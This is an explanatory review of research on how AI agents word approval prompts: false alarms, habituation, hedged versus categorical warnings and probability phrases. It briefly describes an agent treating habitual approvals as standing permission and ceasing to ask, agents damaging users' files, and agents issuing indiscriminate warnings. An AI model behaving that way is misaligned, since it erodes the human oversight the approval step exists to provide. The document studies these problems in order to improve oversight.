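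In every group, the automatic check caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The five groups differed only in the base rate of faults, which ranged from 5% to 81%. As a result, the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were right, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the alarm was right. Students earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for either kind of mistake.

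In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students obeyed almost all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is often false. In the group with the fewest true alarms, students obeyed about 16% of all alarms by the second half of the experiment.

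Ignoring those alarms was usually the right way to earn points. When 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores every one is right 70% of the time. Another 16 of the 35 students obeyed some alarms and ignored others. Those in the 30% group obeyed 47% of alarms on average. A person who does that and can't tell true alarms from false ones is right only about 51% of the time. The remaining three students obeyed nearly every alarm.

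In the other three experiments, students could check the container before deciding, though checking took time. The table shows what those with the least reliable alarm did.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | 14 seconds | Checked it |
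| 4 | 60 | 8 seconds, with a third task to do | Ignored it |

Being able to check alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, no student in the 10% or 30% group ignored more than nine in ten alarms. Decisions after an alarm were correct 98% of the time in the 10% group but only 87% of the time in the 90% group, because students with a reliable alarm often obeyed it without checking. But checking reduced the number of supply orders students completed. The three groups with the least reliable alarms averaged about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

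Making the check slower had little effect, but adding a third task had a larger one. In the fourth experiment, three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarm, which was true 10% of the time, ignored it more than 90% of the time. Students still checked most alarms when 30% were true. A developer who supervises several agents while writing code is probably closer to the fourth experiment than to the second.

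The first experiment also suggests when fewer warnings would be safer. The detector described earlier, which wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions, has a positive predictive value of 8%. It catches 90 of every 100 harmful actions, but if people heeded 16% of its warnings, they would stop only about 14. The stricter version catches about 60, but people would stop more harmful actions with it as long as they heeded at least a quarter of its warnings.

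Wording may help by persuading people to check. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry pictures for a target, with advice from an automatic system. Some students were told they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. Among students whose system was prone to false alarms, those in the cancer version took a second look more often. But the two versions also used different signal colours, and only one version's instructions called the system an alarm, so the description of the danger may not have caused the whole difference.

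An approval prompt can provide a similar check by giving people a quick way to find out whether the warning is true, such as a line naming the target database or a trial run that lists the columns the migration would remove. The laboratory check always revealed the truth, but reading a long script often won't, and Manzey and colleagues leave open how informative a check must be before people stop ignoring alarms. The students also lost the same number of points for either mistake, whereas the two mistakes are rarely equally serious in approvals.

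### Habituation to accurate warnings

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly. It differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice the warning but decide it isn't worth obeying. Making warnings more accurate should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but people can still stop noticing a warning that is always true if it looks the same every time.

People start to habituate to a warning almost as soon as it is repeated. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. The drop was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance each time (polymorphic warnings).

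In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended the work to five consecutive days. They scanned 15 people daily and tracked their eye movements as they viewed images of software, some of which were warnings, and rated how serious the warnings were. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same. The other half varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a growing size. People's eyes settled on fewer points as a warning was repeated, both within a session and from day to day. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. It fell more slowly for the varying warnings but recovered no more overnight than for the others.

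*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) had already reported, probably from the same scans, that varying warnings kept their advantage through a five-day week. Neither paper's scans show what people would do about a warning, because participants only had to look at the images and rate them.

That evidence came from a field experiment in which Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. They told the students to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to a credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data. The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw 7,248 permission warnings, about five each per day, and 2,695 of these contained a forbidden request.

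At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden requests. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning changed in appearance rejected 76%. Varying the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, and the benefit lasted until the experiment ended, though nobody knows whether it would have lasted for months.

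The decline may reflect something closer to the cry-wolf effect as well as habituation. The apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one suffered no harm and may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. The measure also covered only apps with forbidden requests, so it can't distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a change of criterion.

An agent that writes new text for each action already varies the wording of its warnings. But these experiments varied colour, symbols and movement, and a person who has stopped reading won't notice new words. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed a change to a third.

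Randomly changing the appearance of approval prompts also has a drawback. If a quarter of warnings have a red background regardless of the danger, readers can no longer take red as a sign that an action is unusually risky. Reserving a distinct appearance for the few actions that could do serious damage would be safer. The evidence for random variation doesn't come from direct tests of that design, but the distinct appearance would at least stay rare.

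### How much review an agent can ask for

Fatigue with agents' prompts has already contributed to file damage. Of the 290 reports of such damage analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had accepted the risk of letting the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Better wording doesn't help these users because they never see the warnings.

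People who keep their prompts may still review less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it as time went on and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most. The paper interprets this mainly as habituation, arguing that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The paper acknowledges that justified trust may explain part of the change.

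The difference matters to any product that learns from past approvals. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. If an agent treated those approvals as a preference and stopped asking, it would be treating habit or haste as standing permission to act.

Asking about more actions could even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. When the reviewer was sent 64% of 125 difficult actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer was sent all 125, 57% got through, because many arrived after reliability had dropped. This result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, and the simulation involved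 no people, so it doesn't show whether real reviewers' attention declines this steeply.

Turan also tested whether three versions of a language model, acting as cautious, pragmatic and rule-strict reviewers, would agree on which of the 125 actions were risky. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, but the set was deliberately full of borderline cases, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones did.

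The positive predictive value of warnings depends on the reader, because people disagree about what is risky. Under the cautious labels, 45 of the 125 actions were safe, compared with 87 under the pragmatic labels. If an agent warned about all 125, its warnings would be justified 64% of the time by the cautious labels but only 30% by the pragmatic ones. If two developers with these views received the same warnings, only the pragmatic one would come to think that the agent gives too many false alarms. An agent's maker can reduce this problem by letting users say which harms they care about, or by limiting warnings to harms that almost everyone would want to avoid.

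A warning that is the same on every request cannot help people decide which ones to approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about whether it could share particular data with tools such as a travel booking service. Every question carried a caution that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. The caution was correct for five questions, so its positive predictive value was 25%, the same as the base rate.

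Participants had also said which data they thought each task required. The table shows how often they then agreed to share data, either once or always.

| | Shared when they thought it necessary | Shared when they thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Data the task needed** | 89% | 67% |
| **Data the task did not need** | 78% | 38% |

Despite the caution, people who wrongly believed that the task needed the data shared it 78% of the time, and even those who correctly thought it unnecessary shared it 38% of the time. This belief made a large difference to their decisions, but the caution did not help them judge whether the data was needed. A sentence such as "this booking does not need your passport number" would have helped them do so.

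The experiment had no group without the caution, so it can't show whether the caution made people more careful overall. The requests were also imaginary, and participants had first answered questions about privacy, which may have made them warier than usual. Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a model that predicted participants' lasting decisions (always share or never share) with 85% accuracy. It could spare people many prompts, but where they tend to share more than a task needs, predicting their choices accurately will repeat the mistake.

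## Choosing between a hedged and a categorical warning

An agent that warns about the shop's migration has to choose between "will delete the delivery notes" and "may delete the delivery notes". Published advice conflicts. Some designers of clinical alerts recommend definitive statements, while many researchers who study language models want the models to express uncertainty.

### The case for categorical wording

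Isabelle, Ip and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools*, explain how they worded alerts for doctors at an academic medical centre. One alert appeared when a doctor ordered a scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot in the lungs. They wrote "Please assess PE risk" rather than "Risk may be assessed in some patients", reasoning that definitive statements make alerts more effective than probabilistic ones. They cite *Language Matters*, a 1999 paper by Heaps and Henley, for this claim.

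Heaps and Henley tested how wording changes people's perception of hazards and warnings, using labels for a hypothetical household cleaner. Believing a label is a step towards acting on it, but participants had no real cleaner to use or misuse, so the results can't show whether firmer wording leads to better decisions.

Every bottle of a cleaner also carries the same hazard, so a firmer label can make more buyers take care without driving them away from harmless bottles. But an agent's warnings are often false, and wording that makes the true ones more believable will do the same for the false ones.

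Differences in believability can also be very small. In *Developing cancer warning statements for alcoholic beverages*, 364 people rated "Alcohol increases your risk of bowel cancer" and "Alcohol can cause bowel cancer", along with the same pair for breast cancer. They found "increases your risk" more believable by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and found neither wording more relevant to themselves. A difference that small would probably change few decisions. However, the result doesn't settle the choice between "will" and "may", because both phrases leave the outcome uncertain for any one drinker.

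Isabelle and colleagues checked whether three alerting tools picked out the right patients, and 76 of the 77 alerts were justified. They did not compare the alerts' wording with an alternative. Definitive wording suits tools that accurate, but it would suit the shop's agent much less if only 8% of its warnings were right, as in the earlier example.

Their alerts also differ from a categorical warning because "Please assess PE risk" is an instruction, while "this will delete the delivery notes" is a prediction. An instruction can be definite even when the danger is uncertain. For example, an agent can write "Check which database this will run on" without claiming that the notes will be deleted.

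An agent should use categorical wording when it knows the consequence. If the script contains a command to delete the delivery notes, and the agent has confirmed that the command will run on the live database, "may delete" understates what the agent knows.

### The case for hedging

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging on 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

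One group saw AI answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% |
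| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. They were also less keen to use the system. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions on agreement and accuracy, but these were small enough to be due to chance. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group blamed its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

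People also respond to the strength of a hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates all differ by multiples of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

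In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from a language model. Expressing medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than expressing high or low uncertainty, whether or not the model was accurate. But the study compared groups of players. If each player saw the same level of uncertainty throughout, the wording could not have helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. The result does not show that an agent should express medium uncertainty about everything.

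### Doubting an answer and doubting a warning

Both recommendations assume that people give a hedged claim less weight, so they conflict less than they seem to. Researchers who study chatbots usually worry that people will accept a wrong answer, so they want people to give some claims less weight. Designers of clinical alerts want doctors to give warnings more weight, because they worry that doctors will ignore a true one.

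Hedging a chatbot's answer, as in "I'm not sure, but yes," makes people more cautious about accepting it. Hedging a warning in an approval prompt, as in "This may delete the delivery notes," could have the opposite effect, because people would be discounting the danger. In an approval prompt, the closest match to the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested would be a hedged reassurance, such as "I think this only affects the test copy, but I'm not sure."

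None of these experiments tested the same approval prompt with "will" and with "may" and counted the right and wrong approvals, but they can still show what kind of change a hedge produces.

### What hedging did to sensitivity and criterion

Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. They also reported people's accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. We can use these accuracies to approximate d′ and c by treating wrong answers as harmful actions and rejections as denials.

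| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 33% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 44% | 7% | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52% | 11% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 33% | 5% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

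In the first-person group, a hedge barely changed d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, but it lowered c, meaning that people rejected both right and wrong answers more readily. Signal detection theory predicts this for a random hedge, which contains no information about the answer. Impersonal hedges lowered both c and d′, though the underlying percentages are too uncertain to give the fall in d′ much weight.

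More surprisingly, people in the first-person group had a higher d′ than the group that saw no hedges, even on answers without a hedge. They got about 74% of those questions right and 76% of the hedged ones, while the group that saw no hedges got 64% right. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from the hedge on any particular answer. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful throughout. The first-person group reported reading sources and searching the internet somewhat more often than the other group, but those differences could be due to chance.

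Lowering the criterion, c, also improved accuracy because of how the experiment was set up. Half of the AI's answers were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so the best value of c was 0. People who saw no hedges had a c of 0.82, which means they accepted answers too readily, and almost anything that made them more doubtful would have improved their accuracy.

### Why a uniform hedge is uninformative

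If the shop's agent writes "may" in every warning, the developer can't use the word to tell the live database from the test copy. The same is true if every warning says "will".

Reading the word doesn't change the odds of harm, just as reading a warning doesn't when the agent warns about every action. The word can still shift the developer's criterion, making them readier or more reluctant to deny. It can raise d′ only indirectly, for example by persuading the developer to investigate.

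People seem to discount hedges they see all the time. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

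The same people relied on the model more in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty it expressed, including after a hedge. They relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English across all the groups. Hedges are routine in Japanese, and GPT-4o, when prompted to express its certainty, used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges convey less doubt in Japanese because they are so frequent, but the languages differ in other ways too. Participants never saw the complete answers, so the experiment measures willingness to rely and can't give a d′.

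Clinicians make a similar complaint about drug-interaction alerts. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, they said they saw the same blanket statement for whole classes of drugs and were more likely to ignore the advice as a result. One wanted details about the two drugs involved, not a theoretical statement about their class. A fixed disclaimer on a chatbot's answers has the same weakness. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested such a disclaimer and acknowledges that the effect may not last in long-term use.

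### Wording that varies with the risk

A warning becomes more informative when stronger wording appears more often on harmful actions than on harmless ones. In the earlier example, an agent warned about 108 of every 1,000 actions, and nine of those were harmful. Suppose the agent has more evidence, such as the name of the target database, and uses it to choose between strong and mild wording. It gives a strong warning for 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones.

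| Per 1,000 actions | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording on every warning | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Strong wording | 7.2 | 9.9 | 42% |
| Mild wording | 1.8 | 89.1 | 2% |

If a needless denial wastes 15 minutes and an unsafe approval wastes five hours, as before, the developer should deny any action with more than about a 5% chance of being unsafe. Here, that means denying after a strong warning and approving after a mild one. Mistakes across these 108 actions would then waste about 11 hours, compared with 25 hours for denying all of them and 45 for approving all of them. Alarm systems with several levels work on the same principle.

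The strong wording in this example should not be "will cause harm", because that would be false more often than true. Neither wording has to be categorical, because the developer benefits from the difference between them. If the agent has no further evidence, varying the wording only adds noise.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the wording of language models' explanations affects people's confidence in the models' answers. Participants read an explanation and estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct. The 122 people who read the models' default explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Another 179 people read explanations of three lengths that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence.

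People's confidence changed with the wording. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment, this wording carried information about the particular answer. Longer explanations also raised confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate, so a long reassurance in an approval prompt could undo some of the benefit of well-chosen wording.

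Readers can learn a convention like this from ordinary words. *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of press releases, recommends "may cause" for most correlational findings and "can cause" or a direct statement for most experimental findings. The paper argues that consistent use would inform people who know the convention and gradually teach it to everyone else. The benefit depends on writers matching their wording to the evidence, and a model may not do so by default. Most leading language models of 2025 hedged poorly unless carefully prompted, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

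### Hedges that lead to a check

A hedge can also improve decisions by prompting people to look for better evidence. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. One participant said they searched Google when the AI wasn't certain. The extra searches did not raise d′ on the hedged answers, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that a quick search would not answer.

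A pilot study by Sohn (2025) came closer to the ideal result, though with only six participants. Hedges prompted participants to check the sources behind an answer, and participants then rejected the answer mainly when the sources did not support it.

Showing more uncertainty doesn't always lead to more checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other three saw one of these displays:

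- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step in the argument
- the answer with uncertain words shaded in red

Shading words to show the model's uncertainty made people more willing to accept its answers. Those who saw the shading agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. They accepted more of its right answers (89% compared with 83%) and more of its wrong ones (57% compared with 52%). These rates give a c of about 0.70 with shading and 0.49 without, while d′ was similar, at 1.02 and 0.90.

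People who saw the diagram checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One said they had not checked because the AI had already summarised the key information. Their searches were better targeted, though, covering about 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. But none of the displays made people's answers clearly more accurate.

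The displays differed in their graphics and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of where the doubt appeared. Villavicencio and colleagues also left the model's estimates unchanged, even when it was confident and wrong. A detailed risk diagram in an approval prompt might similarly give the developer the impression that someone has already done the checking.

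A hedged warning to the shop's developer should point to a quick check. "This may delete customer data" doesn't indicate where to look. If the agent instead writes "I couldn't tell whether this is the live database," the developer knows what to find out and may be able to do so in seconds by checking the connection settings.

### Doubt about the effect and doubt about whether it is unwanted

"This may delete the delivery notes" can express two doubts. The agent may not know what the migration script will do, for example because it can't tell which database the script will change. Or it may know that the script will delete the notes from the live database, but not whether the shop still needs them.

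The chance of harm combines both:

chance of harm = chance of the effect × chance that the effect is unwanted

If there is a 10% chance that the script will run on the live database, and losing the notes there would certainly be unwanted, the chance of harm is 10%. It is also 10% if the script will certainly delete the live notes but there is only a 10% chance that anyone still needs them. The word "may" fits both cases, but the developer should look up the target database in the first and ask the people who handle deliveries in the second.

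More precise warnings would put the doubt where it belongs:

- "I couldn't confirm which database this will change. If it is the live one, the delivery notes will be lost."
- "This will delete the delivery notes from the live database. I don't know whether anyone still uses them."

Both warnings combine categorical and hedged wording. The agent can often read the script or the connection settings to determine the effect before it asks for approval. It is less likely to be able to determine whether the effect is unwanted, because that depends on the shop's plans and on what the developer meant by tidying up.

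Readers can also mistake a hedge for politeness. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally can be misled. In the medical experiment, some participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or to appear more human, although 102 of the 186 who saw hedges thought it had been unable to answer the question. If a warning states which fact the agent is missing, its doubt is harder to dismiss as politeness.

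### From judging answers to approving actions

People can usually check a chatbot's answer in a couple of minutes, but they may not be able to reverse a deletion they have approved. In the medical experiment, accepting a wrong answer did participants no harm, because it didn't affect their own health. Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms.

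The base rate is different too. First-person hedges led people to reject about 8 more of every 100 wrong answers and 4 more of every 100 right ones, which was a net benefit when half the answers were wrong. Suppose a change of wording increased the shop developer's denials of harmful and safe actions by the same amounts, and 1% of actions were harmful. Per 1,000 actions, it would prevent 0.8 unsafe approvals and add 37 needless denials. If each mistake took up as much time as before, the change would save about four hours and waste nine. If each unsafe approval took up 50 hours, it would save 42 hours and still waste nine.

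When damage takes much longer to repair, the developer should also respond differently to a mild warning. In the example with two wordings, 2% of the actions with a mild warning were harmful, and the developer was right to approve them because the damage took only five hours to repair. If it took 50 hours, the developer should deny any action with more than about a 0.5% chance of harm, including those with a mild warning. "May" would still describe the likelihood accurately, but a developer who had learned to approve actions with that wording would now be wrong to do so.

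The words that tell the reader how likely a loss is can't also convey how serious it would be. For an irreversible deletion, the agent can hedge its prediction and still give a firm instruction: "This may be the live database. Make a backup before you approve."

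## Building a small scale of certainty phrases

Graded warnings use a small set of wordings, each for a different likelihood of harm. In the example above, two wordings were enough to show the shop's developer which migrations to deny. To use graded warnings in a real agent, its maker has to decide how many levels to have and how to word each one. Research on industrial alarms helps with the number of levels, and psychologists have spent decades measuring what probability words mean to people.

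### Industrial alarms with graded messages

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested graded warnings on 44 master's students in the simulated chemical plant from the earlier alarm experiments. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container and couldn't inspect it, so the automatic check's message was their only information about its condition. They lost two points for repairing a sound container or ignoring a faulty one.

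Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. For every group, the automatic check had a d′ of 1.7 and raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 29 of them true. The groups differed only in how many kinds of alert they saw. A red light meant that the chemical's molecular weight was "too high", an amber light "probably too high" and a yellow light "potentially too high". As before, students practised first and then learned how often each message was right.

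| Group | Message | Alerts | True alerts | Share true | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | "too high" | 68 | 29 | 43% | 38 |
| Two wordings | "too high" | 16 | 14 | 88% | 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 52 | 15 | 29% | 12 |
| Three wordings | "too high" | 16 | 14 | 88% | 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 18 | 9 | 50% | 12 |
| | "potentially too high" | 34 | 6 | 18% | 1 |

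Students who saw a single wording ignored 30 of the 68 alerts, a typical cry-wolf effect. Those who saw graded wordings ignored about 40, but they obeyed all 16 alerts with the categorical wording "too high", although about two of those were false.

Students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones when both had the same message, so these counts give a good estimate of their mistakes. The estimates below include one faulty container that the check passed as sound.

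| Group | Faults missed | Needless repairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 14 | 22 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Two wordings | 13 | 11 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Three wordings | 10 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

With three wordings, the students' d′ came close to the check's own d′ of 1.7, so they were using nearly all the information it provided. Wiczorek and colleagues found that each added wording reduced the total number of mistakes. This reduction came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not differ reliably between groups. The estimated fall in missed faults from 14 to 10 may still be real, because groups of about 15 students could easily be too small to confirm it.

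Students who saw two wordings repaired 12 of the 52 containers marked "potentially too high", and would have made about five fewer mistakes if they had ignored all 52. Adding a third wording helped because the alerts left at the lowest level were so rarely true that students almost stopped guessing.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the words, because each wording had its own colour and students knew the percentages. Someone who sees "potentially" in an approval prompt for the first time has had no practice with the term and doesn't know the percentages.

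### When ignoring the weakest phrase is right

About six of the 34 "potentially too high" alerts were for real faults, and students who ignored the alerts missed nearly all of these faults. Ignoring the alerts was still the right choice under the rules of the experiment, because repairing all 34 containers would have lost 56 points on 28 needless repairs, while ignoring all 34 lost about 12.

The right choice changes with the costs, as in the earlier examples. The threshold for denying an action is:

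cost of a needless denial ÷ (cost of a needless denial + cost of an unsafe approval)

If an unsafe approval and a needless denial are equally harmful, the threshold for denying is 50%, above the 18% of "potentially" alerts that were true. If an unsafe approval does more than about five times as much harm as a needless denial, the threshold falls below 18% and the person should deny. The table applies this to 34 warnings from the shop's agent, six of which were true, where a needless denial wastes 15 minutes.

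| Time lost to each unsafe approval | Total if the developer approves all 34 | Total if the developer denies all 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 hours | 7 hours |
| 5 hours | 30 hours | 7 hours |
| 50 hours | 300 hours | 7 hours |

Losing the delivery notes for good belongs in the bottom row, or below it, and a habit of dismissing "potentially" would be dangerous there.

### Extra levels or a stricter alarm

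Students who saw three wordings mostly treated "potentially too high" like "ok" and acted on the rest. A single alarm that didn't go off for "potentially too high" might therefore have worked just as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this with 60 students, comparing the three earlier designs with a stricter single alarm. This alarm went off only for containers that the finest scale would have marked "probably too high" or "too high", and about 69% of its alarms were true.

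The stricter alarm did best. Students obeyed it so consistently that they all made the same number of mistakes. They missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm gave no alert for about seven of the 30, and they had the highest d′. Three wordings gave a higher d′ than the original single alarm, while two wordings gave no clear improvement. Ten of the 14 students who saw three wordings ignored at least 90% of the weakest alerts.

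An agent loses little by leaving out the weakest phrase if people would ignore it anyway, but the seven missed faults then become unavoidable, because nobody can respond to a warning that isn't given. Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers in safety-critical industries would accept an alarm that stays silent in these cases, and suggest the three wordings as a compromise.

Unlike the students, a developer reading an approval prompt can often check a weak warning. Earlier experiments in the same simulated plant found that a quick check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect, so a weak phrase may be worth keeping in a prompt if it comes with a check or a precaution.

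The messages in these experiments also fitted a base rate of 30% faulty containers. If only 1% were faulty and the automatic check kept the same thresholds, "too high" would be right about 14% of the time instead of 88%, "probably too high" about 2%, and "potentially too high" about 0.5%. An agent's phrases should therefore be tied to the chance of harm, which depends on the base rate, and not only to how suspicious an action looks.

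### What "may" and "likely" mean to people

*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (Kucharski, 2026) describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. They also compared pairs of phrases and chose the one that conveyed the higher probability. They split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen".

Anthropic's model Claude analysed the same data for *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) and calculated these medians, among others:

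| Phrase | Median reading |
|---|---|
| "Will happen" | 100% |
| "May happen", "might happen", "could happen" | 40% |
| "Unlikely" | 20% |
| "Almost no chance" | 2% |

Ponce (2026), in *Lost in the Middle*, also found that "may", "might" and "could" had the same median, so a scale that used them for three levels of risk would in effect have one level. "Likely" and "probable" are nearly as hard to separate. When people compared the two directly, 53% chose "likely" as the higher.

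These medians suggest "may" is too strong for many of the warnings it appears in. In the earlier example with two wordings, 42% of the actions with a strong warning were harmful, compared with 2% of those with a mild one. "May delete" would suit the strong warning, but the closest match for the mild one is "almost no chance". A developer who took "may" to mean 40% would greatly overestimate a 2% risk described that way.

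People disagree widely about what these phrases mean, which the medians don't show. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, cite research in which "possible" spanned 63 percentage points for some individual physicians. They also report that patients take probability terms to mean a greater risk than clinicians do.

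An official definition doesn't settle the matter. British intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" for a 40–50% chance, but of all the phrases in Kucharski's quiz, this one produced the most varied answers. The median was 60%, according to *How likely is 'likely'?*

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five phrases whose meanings overlap enough between studies to form a standard set: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". It is surprising that the list includes "possible", because the same paper names it as the one notable exception to broad agreement in a synthesis of 20 studies.

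The standard set is also of little use for small risks. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and estimates 85% for "very likely", 66% for "likely", 20% for "unlikely" and 12% for "very unlikely". An agent often needs to distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.5% one, and both are below the figure for "very unlikely". Dhami and Mandel report that people interpret even terms meant for probabilities under 10% as much higher.

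### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

"There is a small chance of a landslide" and "a landslide is unlikely" can describe the same risk. The first is a positive phrase, which draws attention to the landslide happening, while the second is a negative phrase, which draws attention to it not happening. Dhami and Mandel report that people take more precautions after positive phrases, and that this also produces more false alarms.

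In the experiment behind that finding, 55 people played a landslide expert and each made 48 decisions about whether to evacuate an area. Half the forecasts used negative phrases and half used positive ones. Participants took the two sets of phrases to mean similar probabilities. Landslides followed about 27% of the forecasts, so d′ and c can be roughly estimated from how often participants made each of the two kinds of mistake.

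| Phrasing | Landslide without evacuation | Needless evacuation | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ("unlikely") | 11% of decisions | 17% of decisions | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Positive ("a small probability") | 6% of decisions | 31% of decisions | 1.0 | −0.3 |

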